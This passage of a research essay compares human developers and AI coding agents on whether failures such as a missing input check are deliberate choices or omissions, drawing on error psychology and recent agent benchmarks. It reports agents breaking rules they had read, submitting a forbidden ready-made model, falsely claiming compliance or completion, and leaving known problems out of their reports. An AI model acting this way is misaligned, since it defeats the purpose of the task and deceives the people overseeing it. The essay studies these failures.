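People also change how they work when time is short. Suppose a developer needs 100 minutes to correct the dates in the booking program and another 30 to write the new test. With a two-hour limit, she cannot finish both. She may sensibly correct the dates first, because the company complained about them, and submit her work without the test.

An agent that finishes in 15 minutes is under no such pressure. If it also leaves out the test, it still has 105 minutes left. The limit forced the developer to choose but left the agent with plenty of time, so we can learn little from their records about how either would behave under the same pressure. The records are therefore weak evidence that developers knowingly cut corners while agents overlook requirements.

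Agents can take shortcuts when work is going badly, too. On PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the model it was given. It then broke the rules by submitting a ready-made model, and noted in its code that its own attempts had produced garbage. If only the agents in a study face repeated failure, or only the people face a tight deadline, readers can mistake the effects of those conditions for a difference in character between agents and people.

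A generous time limit doesn't remove all time pressure. METR's baseliners had up to eight hours for a task, but their pay still rewarded speed. A soft limit, such as the four hours in AppSci-Bench, may also affect how much people plan to check their work, even if nobody stops them when it expires.

Researchers can check for this by giving some developers two hours and others three, with the same instructions and pay. They should also record how much time each person had left when they stopped. If developers with three hours usually write the test and those with two hours usually leave it out, the deadline is the likely cause. Researchers could also give agents short and long limits, but the short limit would have to force them to choose what to leave out. An agent that needs 15 minutes, for example, might get a limit of ten.

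## Deliberate choices and omissions as kinds of failure

The developer who ran out of time and the agent with 105 minutes to spare both submitted the booking program without its new test. Both failures are omissions, because the task required that test. An omission can also be deliberate, since the word describes what is missing from the result, not how the failure came about. A common reading of such results, that people fail by deliberate choice and models by omission, therefore contrasts two categories that can overlap.

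### Two questions about a missing check

Suppose the company now wants a web form where customers can change the number of guests in a booking. The instruction links to the project's guide for contributors, which requires the server to check every submitted value before storing it, a practice called input validation. The finished form saves changes without this check, so a customer can change a booking to minus three guests.

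To classify this failure, a researcher has to ask whether the developer did something wrong or left something undone, and whether she had the requirement in mind at the time. The table gives an example of each combination. In the bottom row, a colleague had written the check before the developer started.

| | Requirement in view | Requirement not in view |
|---|---|---|
| Something left undone | She skips the check to meet a deadline | She means to write the check at the end and forgets |
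| Something done | She deletes the check because it makes a test fail | She pastes in an older copy of the file, which overwrites the check |

A failure can be both deliberate and an omission, so the claim that people choose and models omit compares overlapping categories. If a developer and an agent both skip a check to save time, the developer's failure could be counted as a choice and the agent's as an omission, and the same behavior would become evidence that people and agents fail differently. A fair comparison needs to establish, for every failure on each side, whether it was deliberate and whether it was an omission.

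The rows also need a convention for separating actions from omissions, because "she left out the check" and "she wrote code that stores unchecked values" describe the same act. One workable rule is to count a failure as a wrong action if undoing a change made during the run would repair it without breaking anything else, and as an omission if the repair needs new code. Applying this rule requires the version history, because the finished code looks the same whether the developer deleted the check or never wrote it.

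### One form, four developers

The version history helps much less with the columns. Suppose four developers submit identical code, and none of them ever wrote the check. Each has a different explanation for the missing check, and each explanation corresponds to something an agent might do.

| Why the check is missing | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| To save time | She knows the rule but spends her last half hour on the page layout | It writes that it will skip validation to finish sooner, then submits |
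| Forgotten | She plans to add the check after the layout and never returns to it | It lists the check as a step, works through many long tool results, and submits without it |
| Not known | She never opens the guide and thinks the browser's own check is enough, although anyone can bypass it | It never opens the guide, and does not mention a server check when asked what such a form needs |
| Thought out of scope | She reads the rule but believes a shared library already checks all input | It opens the guide, then writes that existing code handles validation, without looking at that code |

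The developer who thought the check was out of scope is the hardest to classify. She would say that she left it out on purpose, but she would deny breaking the rule on purpose, because she believed the library already met it. Her omission is therefore not a deliberate choice in the sense of knowing about a requirement and deciding not to meet it. If survey researchers asked only whether she left the check out on purpose, they would count it as one anyway.

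Some omissions in real benchmarks are just as ambiguous. *TeamBench* (2026) divides tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier, and its default scorer requires the verifier's written sign-off. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzed TeamBench's published runs and found that agents working alone often never wrote the sign-off. With the default scorer, the full team passed 35.4% of the time and a fully informed single agent 15.9%. When the reanalysis counted runs that lacked only the sign-off as passes, the figures became 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The single agents may have lost track of the sign-off, or treated it as pointless when nobody else was there to verify the work, but the scores would be the same in either case.

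### Reason's errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason explains his widely used classification of errors in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*. The classification starts from what the person intended. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was inadequate.

In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake, which means misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one or failing to apply a good one. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake. *What do family physicians consider an error*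 describes slips, in Reason's sense, as observable actions linked to attention, and lapses as more internal failures of memory. Slips are therefore more likely to show up in a trace than lapses, which may leave only a gap.

In these terms, the developer who forgot had a lapse, and the one who did not know made a knowledge-based mistake. The one who relied on the library made a rule-based mistake, because "don't repeat a check that the library makes" is usually a good rule. A slip could also produce the same code. A developer used to software that validates forms automatically might write the form as she always does, without adding a check. Reason describes a similar slip by a bus driver in Wales, who took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low bridge, killing six people.

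The developer who saved time committed what Reason calls a violation. His next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes violations as departures from rules that are usually deliberate but not meant to cause harm. A violation is not necessarily an error. Reason's 1990 definition of an error, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, requires that a plan fail to achieve its intended outcome, and the developer's plan to deliver a form on time succeeded. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, treats errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. They therefore need different remedies, since a reminder would help someone who forgot the check but not someone who had decided to skip it.

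People can also break a rule without deciding to. When workers at a petrochemical plant explained why they did not follow written procedures, some said the job would never get done if they did, and others said people did not know the procedure existed. Counting every broken rule as a choice therefore overstates how often people break rules deliberately.

Omissions are very common in people. Reason notes that they can begin at any of four stages: the person may leave the action out of the plan, forget the intention, skip the step while working, or fail to notice the gap when checking. For this reason, he expects omissions to be the most frequent type of human error, and says that they are. An earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), reported that simple omissions were the largest category of human problems identified in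 nuclear power plant operations. It also cites an industry analysis of incidents from 1983 and 1984, in which failure to follow procedures made up only 16% of the human performance problems, compared with 18% for lack of knowledge or training and 43% for faulty procedures or documents.

Running a reactor differs from programming, so these proportions may not apply to programming. They are still a reason not to assume that omission is characteristic of models.

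Reason's categories also depend on knowing what someone intended, and they can overlap. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* used them to classify errors and found that some fitted more than one category. A developer might put off the check to save time and then forget it, which combines a choice with a lapse.

### Fowler's deliberate and inadvertent debt

Programmers make a similar distinction about design flaws that make later work on a program harder. They call these flaws "technical debt" because the extra effort resembles interest on a loan. In *Technical Debt Quadrant*, Fowler (2009) classifies this debt as deliberate or inadvertent, and as prudent or reckless.

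A team takes on prudent, deliberate technical debt when it has considered whether an earlier release is worth the extra work later. Leaving validation out of a form might be prudent if two colleagues are going to try it for a day, but reckless if the form is about to go public. Fowler thinks a team that knows good practice but decides it has no time for clean code is usually being reckless, because people underestimate how soon good design saves time. We therefore can't tell whether a decision was sensible just from knowing that the resulting failure was deliberate.

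Inadvertent debt is reckless when a team does not know good practice, and prudent when a capable team learns what the design should have been, perhaps only after a year on a project. For example, a team might validate every form carefully and later realise that all the checks belonged in one shared place. Fowler considers prudent inadvertent debt inevitable. His examples of inadvertent debt involve ignorance or later learning, and neither describes very well a developer who knew the rule but forgot it.

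In *We must ship now and deal with consequences*, the programmer Robert C. Martin, writing as Uncle Bob (2009), agreed with most of this but claimed that inadvertent, imprudent debt is the most common kind. He wrote that developers often make a mess without knowing it. If he is right, most bad code written by people does not come from deliberate choice. His claim is an experienced programmer's opinion and does not rest on a count of cases, but the opposite view, that developers mostly know what they are leaving out, also needs a count to support it.

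### When a failure counts as a choice

Researchers can reasonably call a failure a deliberate choice if the requirement was available, the person or agent noticed it and could feasibly have met it, and the decision responded to reasons. Each of these conditions can be tested through behaviour, so researchers can apply them to a model without settling whether models have intentions.

The requirement was available if it was in the instructions or somewhere the developer could reasonably be expected to look. For an agent, the harness can record all the text it passes to the model, so researchers can check whether that text included the guide. The model may also have learned about validation in training, which researchers can test by asking it, in a separate run, what a safe form needs. But a model that learned the general practice may still have had no information that this project requires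 it.

A requirement can be available to a developer or a model without registering. The developer may scroll past it, and the model may receive it in its input but act no differently. If an agent mentions the rule in its trace, that is evidence that the rule registered. The lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't, because some of the reasoning may not be visible. Another test is to run the task with and without the rule. If agents write the check in six of 20 runs either way, there is no sign that the rule registered. If they write it in 18 runs with the rule and six without, the rule usually registers, though perhaps not in the two runs that failed. Experiments on agents that had demonstrably read a rule can provide further evidence.

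There must also have been a feasible way to comply. Reason describes railway workers whose rules forbade standing between moving wagons. Some couplings were so short that workers could attach them only while the wagons were pressing together, so the only immediate way to do the job was to break the rule. The developer who ran out of time on the booking program was in a similar position.

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions. Researchers can roughly test this by giving the model the finished form and asking it only to add the check. If it succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, it probably didn't leave the check out of the full task because it lacked the ability.

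The last condition is that the decision would change if the reasons for and against complying changed. Reason sees violations as the result of weighing benefits, such as saved time, against risks, such as an accident. The developer who skipped the check to save time would be more likely to write it if she had another hour or learned that the form was going public. A reminder near the end would probably be enough for the one who forgot, and an explanation for the one who did not know. The one who relied on the shared library would need to see that it does not check the input.

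Researchers can make the same changes for an agent and measure which ones lead it to include the missing check. The versions must differ in only one respect. For example, telling the agent that the form will be public might also remind it about validation, so both versions should mention the rule.

AppSci-Bench includes a related test in which a simulated business user pushes the agent to cut corners. Srivastava and colleagues found that agents largely resisted explicit pushback but gave in every time the user tried to get them to drop validation (which may not mean input validation). This is consistent with agents choosing to skip validation because the user wants them to. But the evidence is weak, with only 24 scorable cases across six kinds of pressure. A request to drop a check may also change what the task requires, so the agent could be following a new instruction rather than choosing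 to break the old one.

An agent might write more checks whenever it reads "public" simply because the two often occur together in its training data, so this response alone doesn't show a deliberate choice. Researchers can partly address this by giving the same reason in different words, and by adding facts that should cancel it, such as a separate service that rejects bad values before they reach the form. An agent that still adds the checks when the reason is reworded, and leaves them out when the reason no longer applies, behaves as a deliberate chooser would. It remains open whether the agent also has intentions in the way a person does, but a comparison of failures needs only the behavioural pattern.

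These tests are easier to run on agents than on people. A developer cannot repeat a task with no memory of the first attempt, so researchers have to compare groups of developers or ask each one what they were thinking.

### Firestone's performance and competence

The feasibility condition depends on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that appear to float. They seem to know that unsupported things fall, and drop toys because they control their hands poorly.

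Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples mostly from image recognition. The first is to give machines human limits, such as a simulated retina. The second is to make people work under a machine's constraints. Zhou and Firestone did this by asking people to label meaningless patterns using only the labels available to a machine, and people agreed with the machine's odd answers more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to people and machines separately, much as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money.

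Some differences remain even after researchers remove the obvious constraints. Firestone describes a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks that were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Those networks are now outdated, but the reasoning still applies. A gap that remains under these conditions is more likely to reflect a real difference in ability.

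Firestone's distinction groups the four developers differently from Reason's or Fowler's.

| Why the check is missing | Reason | Fowler | Firestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save time | Violation | Deliberate | Performance |
| Forgotten | Lapse | Inadvertent | Performance |
| Not known | Knowledge-based mistake | Inadvertent | Competence |
| Thought out of scope | Rule-based mistake | Inadvertent | Performance |

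Three of the four could have written the check, but only one deliberately broke the rule. An agent's ability to validate input therefore does not show that it left out the check on purpose.

One objection is that the distinction between ability and performance can excuse any failure, since someone can always suggest another constraint that hid the ability. Firestone accepts that a later test might reveal an ability that earlier ones missed, and notes that theorists still debate the distinction's exact status. Researchers can limit the excuses by naming the suspected constraint in advance and testing without it. A company that has to repair the form may reasonably care only about performance.

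*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) considers the complaint that the distinction between competence and performance treats models too much like people, because it relies on a notion of knowledge that properly applies only to humans. The paper also points out that psychologists use the distinction to argue both that good performance can hide a lack of competence and that poor performance can hide competence, while researchers who study language models use it almost only for the first argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second, in which a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer.

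The same caution applies to human scores. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how people do on a set of visual puzzles, warns that its average scores come from internet workers paid at a particular rate and could change with different incentives or time limits. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", in which people judge nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. A reader may do something similar by assuming that a developer had a good reason to leave out validation but that an agent left it out by mistake.

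### Failing on the same tasks

Researchers sometimes compare failures without asking about causes at all, by checking whether two sides fail on the same tasks. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency and measure it with Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two sides agree on a task if both pass it or both fail it. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their results were independent. A κ of 1 means they agree on every task, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts.

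Suppose a developer and an agent each pass six of ten tasks, and they get the same result on eight. By chance, both would pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so expected agreement is 52%. Then κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Even a κ this high could arise by chance, because if each passed six tasks at random, they would agree on at least eight about 12% of the time.

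A difference in pass rates also limits κ. If the developer passed nine of ten tasks and the agent passed six, their results could agree on at most seven, and κ could not exceed 0.29. A low κ may therefore partly reflect the difference in pass rates.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and 16 standard image-recognition networks. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, consistency between people and networks was close to zero. People agreed with each other well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with each other even more. This was good evidence that people and networks did not tend to make errors on the same images, at least for networks of that period.

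But κ cannot show how each side failed, because it uses only whether each side passed or failed each task. In the ten-task example, the developer and the agent failed three of the same tasks. Suppose that in each of those tasks, both built a form without validation. κ is 0.58 whether the developer skipped the checks to save time and the agent never opened the guide, or both forgot the checks.

Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always give the same output. They conclude that systems with similar strategies must make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove the strategies are similar.

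When failures vary by chance, a low κ does not necessarily mean that people and agents fail in different ways. If an agent forgets validation at random on 40% of forms, the κ between two of its runs will average about zero, although both runs fail in the same way. On ComponentBench, about a sixth of the tasks changed result between GPT-5 mini's two runs, which gives a κ of about 0.65. Researchers should compare any κ between people and agents with a figure like this, since a value of 0.58 would be almost as high as GPT-5 mini's agreement with itself.

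To compare causes of failure on the same tasks, researchers can use only the tasks that both sides failed. In the ten-task example, that leaves three pairs of failures.

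## Evidence for telling choices from omissions in developers and agents

To explain those three pairs of failures, researchers would probably ask the developer why she left out the check, and then read the agent's trace or just its finished code. With these methods, they can label the same failure differently. A developer who has to give a reason will usually find one, and many of the likely answers sound like choices, such as being short of time or thinking the check unimportant. Code with a missing check contains no reason, so a reader is likely to record an omission. Researchers who gathered evidence this way could therefore conclude that developers leave checks out by choice and agents by omission, even if both failed for the same causes.

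### Asking people for their reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably report the causes of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses experiments in which the researchers knew the cause because they had controlled it. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. The pair on the far right was the choice of 40% of shoppers, and the pair on the far left of 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

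Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming a plausible cause, and that they are right when it happens to be the real one. A developer who forgot a check might therefore sincerely report that she ran out of time, because time pressure is a plausible reason for leaving it out. She also has some reason to prefer that account, since a deliberate trade-off sounds more professional than forgetting.

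Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they were paying attention to, even if they don't know what caused their behaviour. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that what people say they are thinking during a task is more reliable than their explanations afterwards. "When did you last think about validation?" is therefore a better question for a developer than "Why did you leave it out?" METR recorded its baseliners' screens and audio to catch cheating, but the same recordings could also show whether someone had opened the contributors' guide.

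A few reports, even perfectly accurate ones, give only a rough estimate of how often failures are deliberate choices. If three developers fail and all three report a deliberate choice, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such failures that are choices runs from 29% to 100%. Most failures in the wider group could therefore still have other causes.

That interval assumes the reports are accurate. Suppose only 40% of failures are really choices, everyone who made a choice says so, and half of the others also describe their failure as a choice. Then 70% of developers who fail will report a choice, and all three in a group of three will do so about a third of the time.

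### Time pressure and missed checks in TeamBench

The human study in *TeamBench* shows that self-reports and observed behaviour can differ. In 11 sessions, three people took the roles of planner, executor and verifier, under the same restrictions as the agents. In a survey afterwards, they could select up to three factors that they thought had most affected the outcome. Time pressure appeared in 17 of the 32 responses, missing information in 14 and missed verification in only four.

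The paper contrasts that last figure with the model verifiers' 49.4% approval rate for submissions that failed the benchmark's scorer. A reader could easily conclude that people ran out of time while models failed to check.

The human verifiers approved all ten of the team submissions that failed, so people did no better than the models when measured the same way. The reported difference between them comes mainly from what the researchers counted. For the models, they counted faulty work that a verifier approved, but for people, they counted how often someone blamed verification in a survey. A verifier who never notices a fault can't report missing it, so a survey will undercount unnoticed omissions.

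Neither approval rate is precise. The researchers scored the human work later by replaying the saved files, and they could not fully reproduce the environment for one of the tests, so some of the ten submissions may really have passed. Most of the team tasks were also hard. The models' 49.4% covers only runs in which the verifier gave a verdict, and including runs without one lowers it to 22.3%. The 32 survey responses came from nine people, so a few hurried participants could account for much of the reported time pressure.

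In another 17 sessions, one person acted as verifier for two agents. Participants approved the work in 16 sessions, although it passed the later scoring in only four. The median session lasted three minutes. In nine sessions, participants rated how often they had overridden the scorer at or above the midpoint of a scale from "never" to "always". Some approvals may therefore have been deliberate, while others may reflect trust in work that nobody had examined closely.

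### Rules that agents had read

An agent's closest equivalent to a self-report is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Anthropic tested such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a design much like that of the stocking experiment. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

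Both models are now old, and the result depends on the kind of hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR found that models' reasoning was much more revealing when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing. Leaving out a check requires no such reasoning, so it is probably closer to the simple hints, and an agent's silence about a rule is weak evidence of whether it chose to ignore the rule or overlooked it.

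*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break rules they have demonstrably seen. It tested 12 open models (ones anyone can download) on 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could not both finish the work and obey a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the agents were told to keep going until they finished, they broke the rule in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of these violations, the agent had already seen the rule. A model judge examined a sample of 98 violations and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of them (89%).

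Lack of awareness cannot explain most of those violations. The agents could also have complied by stopping and reporting that the work was incomplete. Their behaviour also changed with circumstances. The violation rate was 32.2% without the instructions to keep going, and 8.5% when those instructions were present but the user stated the same rule. Agents cited the user's goal as a reason in 83% of the judged violations. All four conditions for a deliberate choice therefore have at least some support, which is strong evidence against the idea that models fail only by omission.

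However, the scenarios were designed to create a conflict, so they cannot show how many ordinary omissions are choices. The booking form involves no such conflict, because an agent can both finish it and validate the input. Some agents may also have written down a rule and then wrongly decided that it did not apply, which would be a mistake rather than a choice to break it. The models also differed greatly. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%, so a general statement about how agents fail would not describe either model very well.

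An evaluator who read only the agents' final reports would have missed most of the violations, including many that followed a written note of the rule. Of the 178 violations in the full judged sample, agents disclosed 67 (38%) as violations, sometimes with a justification. In another 60 (34%), they falsely reported that they had complied. In most of the rest, they described the action without saying that it broke a rule.

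### Flaws that agents can recognise

An agent can also make a mistake that it has the knowledge to avoid. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing code was insecure.

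For three of the models, the researchers asked the agent two follow-up questions about each insecure solution, in separate copies of the conversation so that neither answer could affect the other. Agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of reviews when asked whether the code contained any bugs. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed existing code with a similar flaw. But their original final messages had seldom warned of the problem, at rates between 0% and 11.8% depending on the model.

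Most of these agents evidently knew enough to recognise the flaw when reviewing the code, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation in most cases. The reviews cannot distinguish choice from forgetting, because a developer who forgot about validation while writing the code would also find the gap if asked to look for bugs.

The explanations suggest instead that agents misapplied a rule that usually works. Following a project's existing code is normally good practice, much like relying on a shared library to check input. We have better grounds for believing the stated reason here than in the stocking experiment, because changing only the existing code changed how often agents wrote insecure code. Individual explanations could still be wrong, since agents sometimes wrote insecure code even when the surrounding code was secure.

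The samples are fairly small. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are both consistent with a sample of 33 insecure solutions. If the 33 solutions were independent, Astra's recognition rate of 75.8% would have a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. But they came from only 20 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Gaps that agents do not report

There is also good evidence that agents stop work with gaps they never mention. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps limited to two to four hours per step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no failing test or missing requirement.

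Lack of time explains few of these failures. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the available time, leaving at least 77 minutes unused. Agents cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in 3% of failed steps.

In another 26% of failed steps, the agent named specific gaps and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. These steps are better candidates for deliberate choices, but some agents may have tried to fix the problem and failed. Giving the agent only the missing part as a separate task would help rule that out.

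The 52% may also include several kinds of failure. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout program that passed every test it could see but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only two of the visible tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 in the hidden set, and the agent apparently didn't know that anything was missing. In another run, the same model used a type checker (a tool that finds inconsistent uses of data), which flagged 11 methods. The agent dismissed the warnings because it judged the methods acceptable, as a developer might dismiss a warning about validation because she believes the library handles it.

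An agent may also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly. A model with the full record of the work answered 92.7% correctly, but the same model with only the agents' messages to the user answered 52.0%. In one case, an agent had worked out that a password change could cause a server error for some users but did not explain this in its progress reports. A researcher who relied on those reports could easily have concluded that the agent never noticed the problem. Multi-step SWE's 52% therefore measures what agents disclosed, and the share of gaps they overlooked could be considerably lower.

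METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 is an earlier example of failures that look like omissions. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand, recorded five kinds of problem, and judged that none of the patches could be merged as it stood.

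| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. For those that passed the tests, METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make each one ready to merge.

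The categories describe what was wrong with the patches, so we cannot tell from them whether the agent overlooked the missing tests or decided that it had written enough. We also don't know how often a developer's first draft has the same faults, because the accepted human patches had already been reviewed. Even after review, maintainers in METR's later merge study rejected about a third of the human patches they saw. The results also come from one early-2025 model in a basic harness, and much stronger models have appeared since.

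### How labels depend on the labeller

Researchers can read the same trace and disagree about how the agent failed. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had models manage two simulated workers who bought parts in Cairo and assembled desk lamps. For each of 30 trials, 15 by GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 by Claude Opus 5.5, they marked whether each of four failures occurred, such as buying too few lamp stands. This gave 120 yes-or-no labels. One instance of each model then judged the trials for the same four failures, using written audits with the trial names removed.

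The two model raters agreed on 107 of the 120 labels (κ = 0.78). They agreed less with the researchers (κ = 0.65 for Opus and 0.50 for Sol). One of the failures was an omission in which the agent gave up searching for a scarce part while more were still available. The researchers found it in 7 of Sol's 15 trials (47%), while both model raters found it in 14 (93%).

Ahmed and Khalil marked 43 failures in total, the Opus rater 62 and the Sol rater 75. Combined with the κ values, these totals imply that in nearly every disagreement between a model and the researchers, the model had marked a failure that the researchers had not. The models apparently needed less evidence to mark a failure. Their strong agreement with each other shows that they used a similar threshold, but not that the threshold was right.

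If researchers labelled the developers' failures by hand but used a model to label the larger set of agent traces, the agents could appear to make twice as many omissions even if both groups had behaved identically. The same raters should therefore label both groups.

Having the same rater label the reports again does not remove this problem. Zeng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify the agents' final reports, and κ was 0.90 when it classified 209 of them again. The model was consistent, but a person with a different threshold might still have disagreed with it throughout.

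Human annotators also disagree about what a report includes. Xu and colleagues asked two annotators whether agents' reports mentioned particular facts, and whether they gave enough detail to answer a question about them. Agreement (κ) was about 0.63 for mentions and 0.64 for sufficient detail. By the annotators' estimates, more than half of the lost information came from facts that a report mentioned too vaguely. Whether such a fact counts as omitted depends on the rule used, so researchers need to set the rule before they start.

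Comparing agents with developers requires similar records of both. Researchers could turn screen recordings of developers and agent traces into the same kind of timeline, listing the files opened, the changes made, the tests run and the time remaining. Raters could then label the failures without knowing which came from people. Any explanations from the developers or agents would be separate evidence, collected by asking both the same questions, preferably before anyone sees a score. If the timeline and the explanations do not settle the cause, the correct label is "unknown".

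### Interventions that separate the explanations

Changing the conditions and observing what happens gives better evidence than asking developers or agents for their reasons. For the missing validation in the booking form, four simple changes lead to different predictions depending on whether it was a choice or an omission.

| Why the check is missing | Reminder to follow the guide | More time | Request to review the work | Reward for meeting every requirement | Remedy |
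|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To save time | Little change | Check added | Names a gap she already knew about | Check added | A realistic deadline, or a reward that covers the check |
| Forgotten | Check added | Little change | Finds the gap | Some improvement, if she checks her work | A checklist or an automatic test |
| Not known | Little change, unless she then reads the guide | Little change | Misses the gap | Little change | State the rule in the instructions |
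| Thought out of scope | Little change | Little change | Says that the library handles it | Little change, unless she tests the library | A test that shows what the library lets through |

No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether a developer left out a check by choice or by mistake. For example, a developer who skipped the check to save time and one who forgot it may both notice that it is missing when they review their own work. Extra time, however, should help only the developer who skipped it to save time.

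Most real interventions also change more than one thing. Sun and colleagues tested a reminder that told agents to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. With insecure code nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 42% to 68%. We would expect this rise if some agents had overlooked security. But the reminder also implied that the user cares about security, so it may also have changed the agents' priorities. A control group could receive an equally emphatic message about something irrelevant, such as the page layout, or a message that security matters without advice about what to check.

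Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a secure solution about a third of the time when the nearby code was insecure, but never when it was secure. Forgetting alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The agents seem to have kept treating the existing code as an example to follow. If so, repairing that code is a better remedy than a reminder. In a separate set of tasks, where agents wrote web applications alongside existing ones, they also benefited less from secure examples when warned not to copy bugs than when told to follow the existing style.

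To test the effect of information, Ahmed and Khalil gave the models a one-page note that explained where to buy parts and who could wire them, and warned of earlier managers' mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial and Claude Opus 5.5's from 2.2 to 4.6. Sol was clearly capable of much better, and a lack of knowledge probably explains a good part of its original result. Because the note mixed facts with reminders, the experiment cannot separate ignorance from forgetting. The researchers had also revised the note to address Sol's mistakes, which may be why Opus gained less.

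*Unfinished-Bench* comes closest to a test of changed incentives. Instructions to keep going raised violations of document rules by 11.4 percentage points, as we would expect if agents weighed the rule against the goal. Longer runs could also explain the increase by giving agents more chances to lose track of the rule, since the median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. But among the task pairs in which the agent broke the rule only with those instructions, half of the violations came before the harness had sent any follow-up message. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to the instruction to continue, which seems the more likely explanation for at least that half.

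A longer time limit is a weak test for agents that stop before time runs out, as most did in *Multi-step SWE*. Asking these agents to continue, but not telling them what is missing, would be more informative.

Testing even a simple intervention on developers takes many people. Suppose a reminder raises the share of developers who write the check from 40% to 80%, a very large effect. A study would need about 23 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or 46 people for one intervention on one task. With five in each group, Fisher's test would detect the effect only about 14% of the time.
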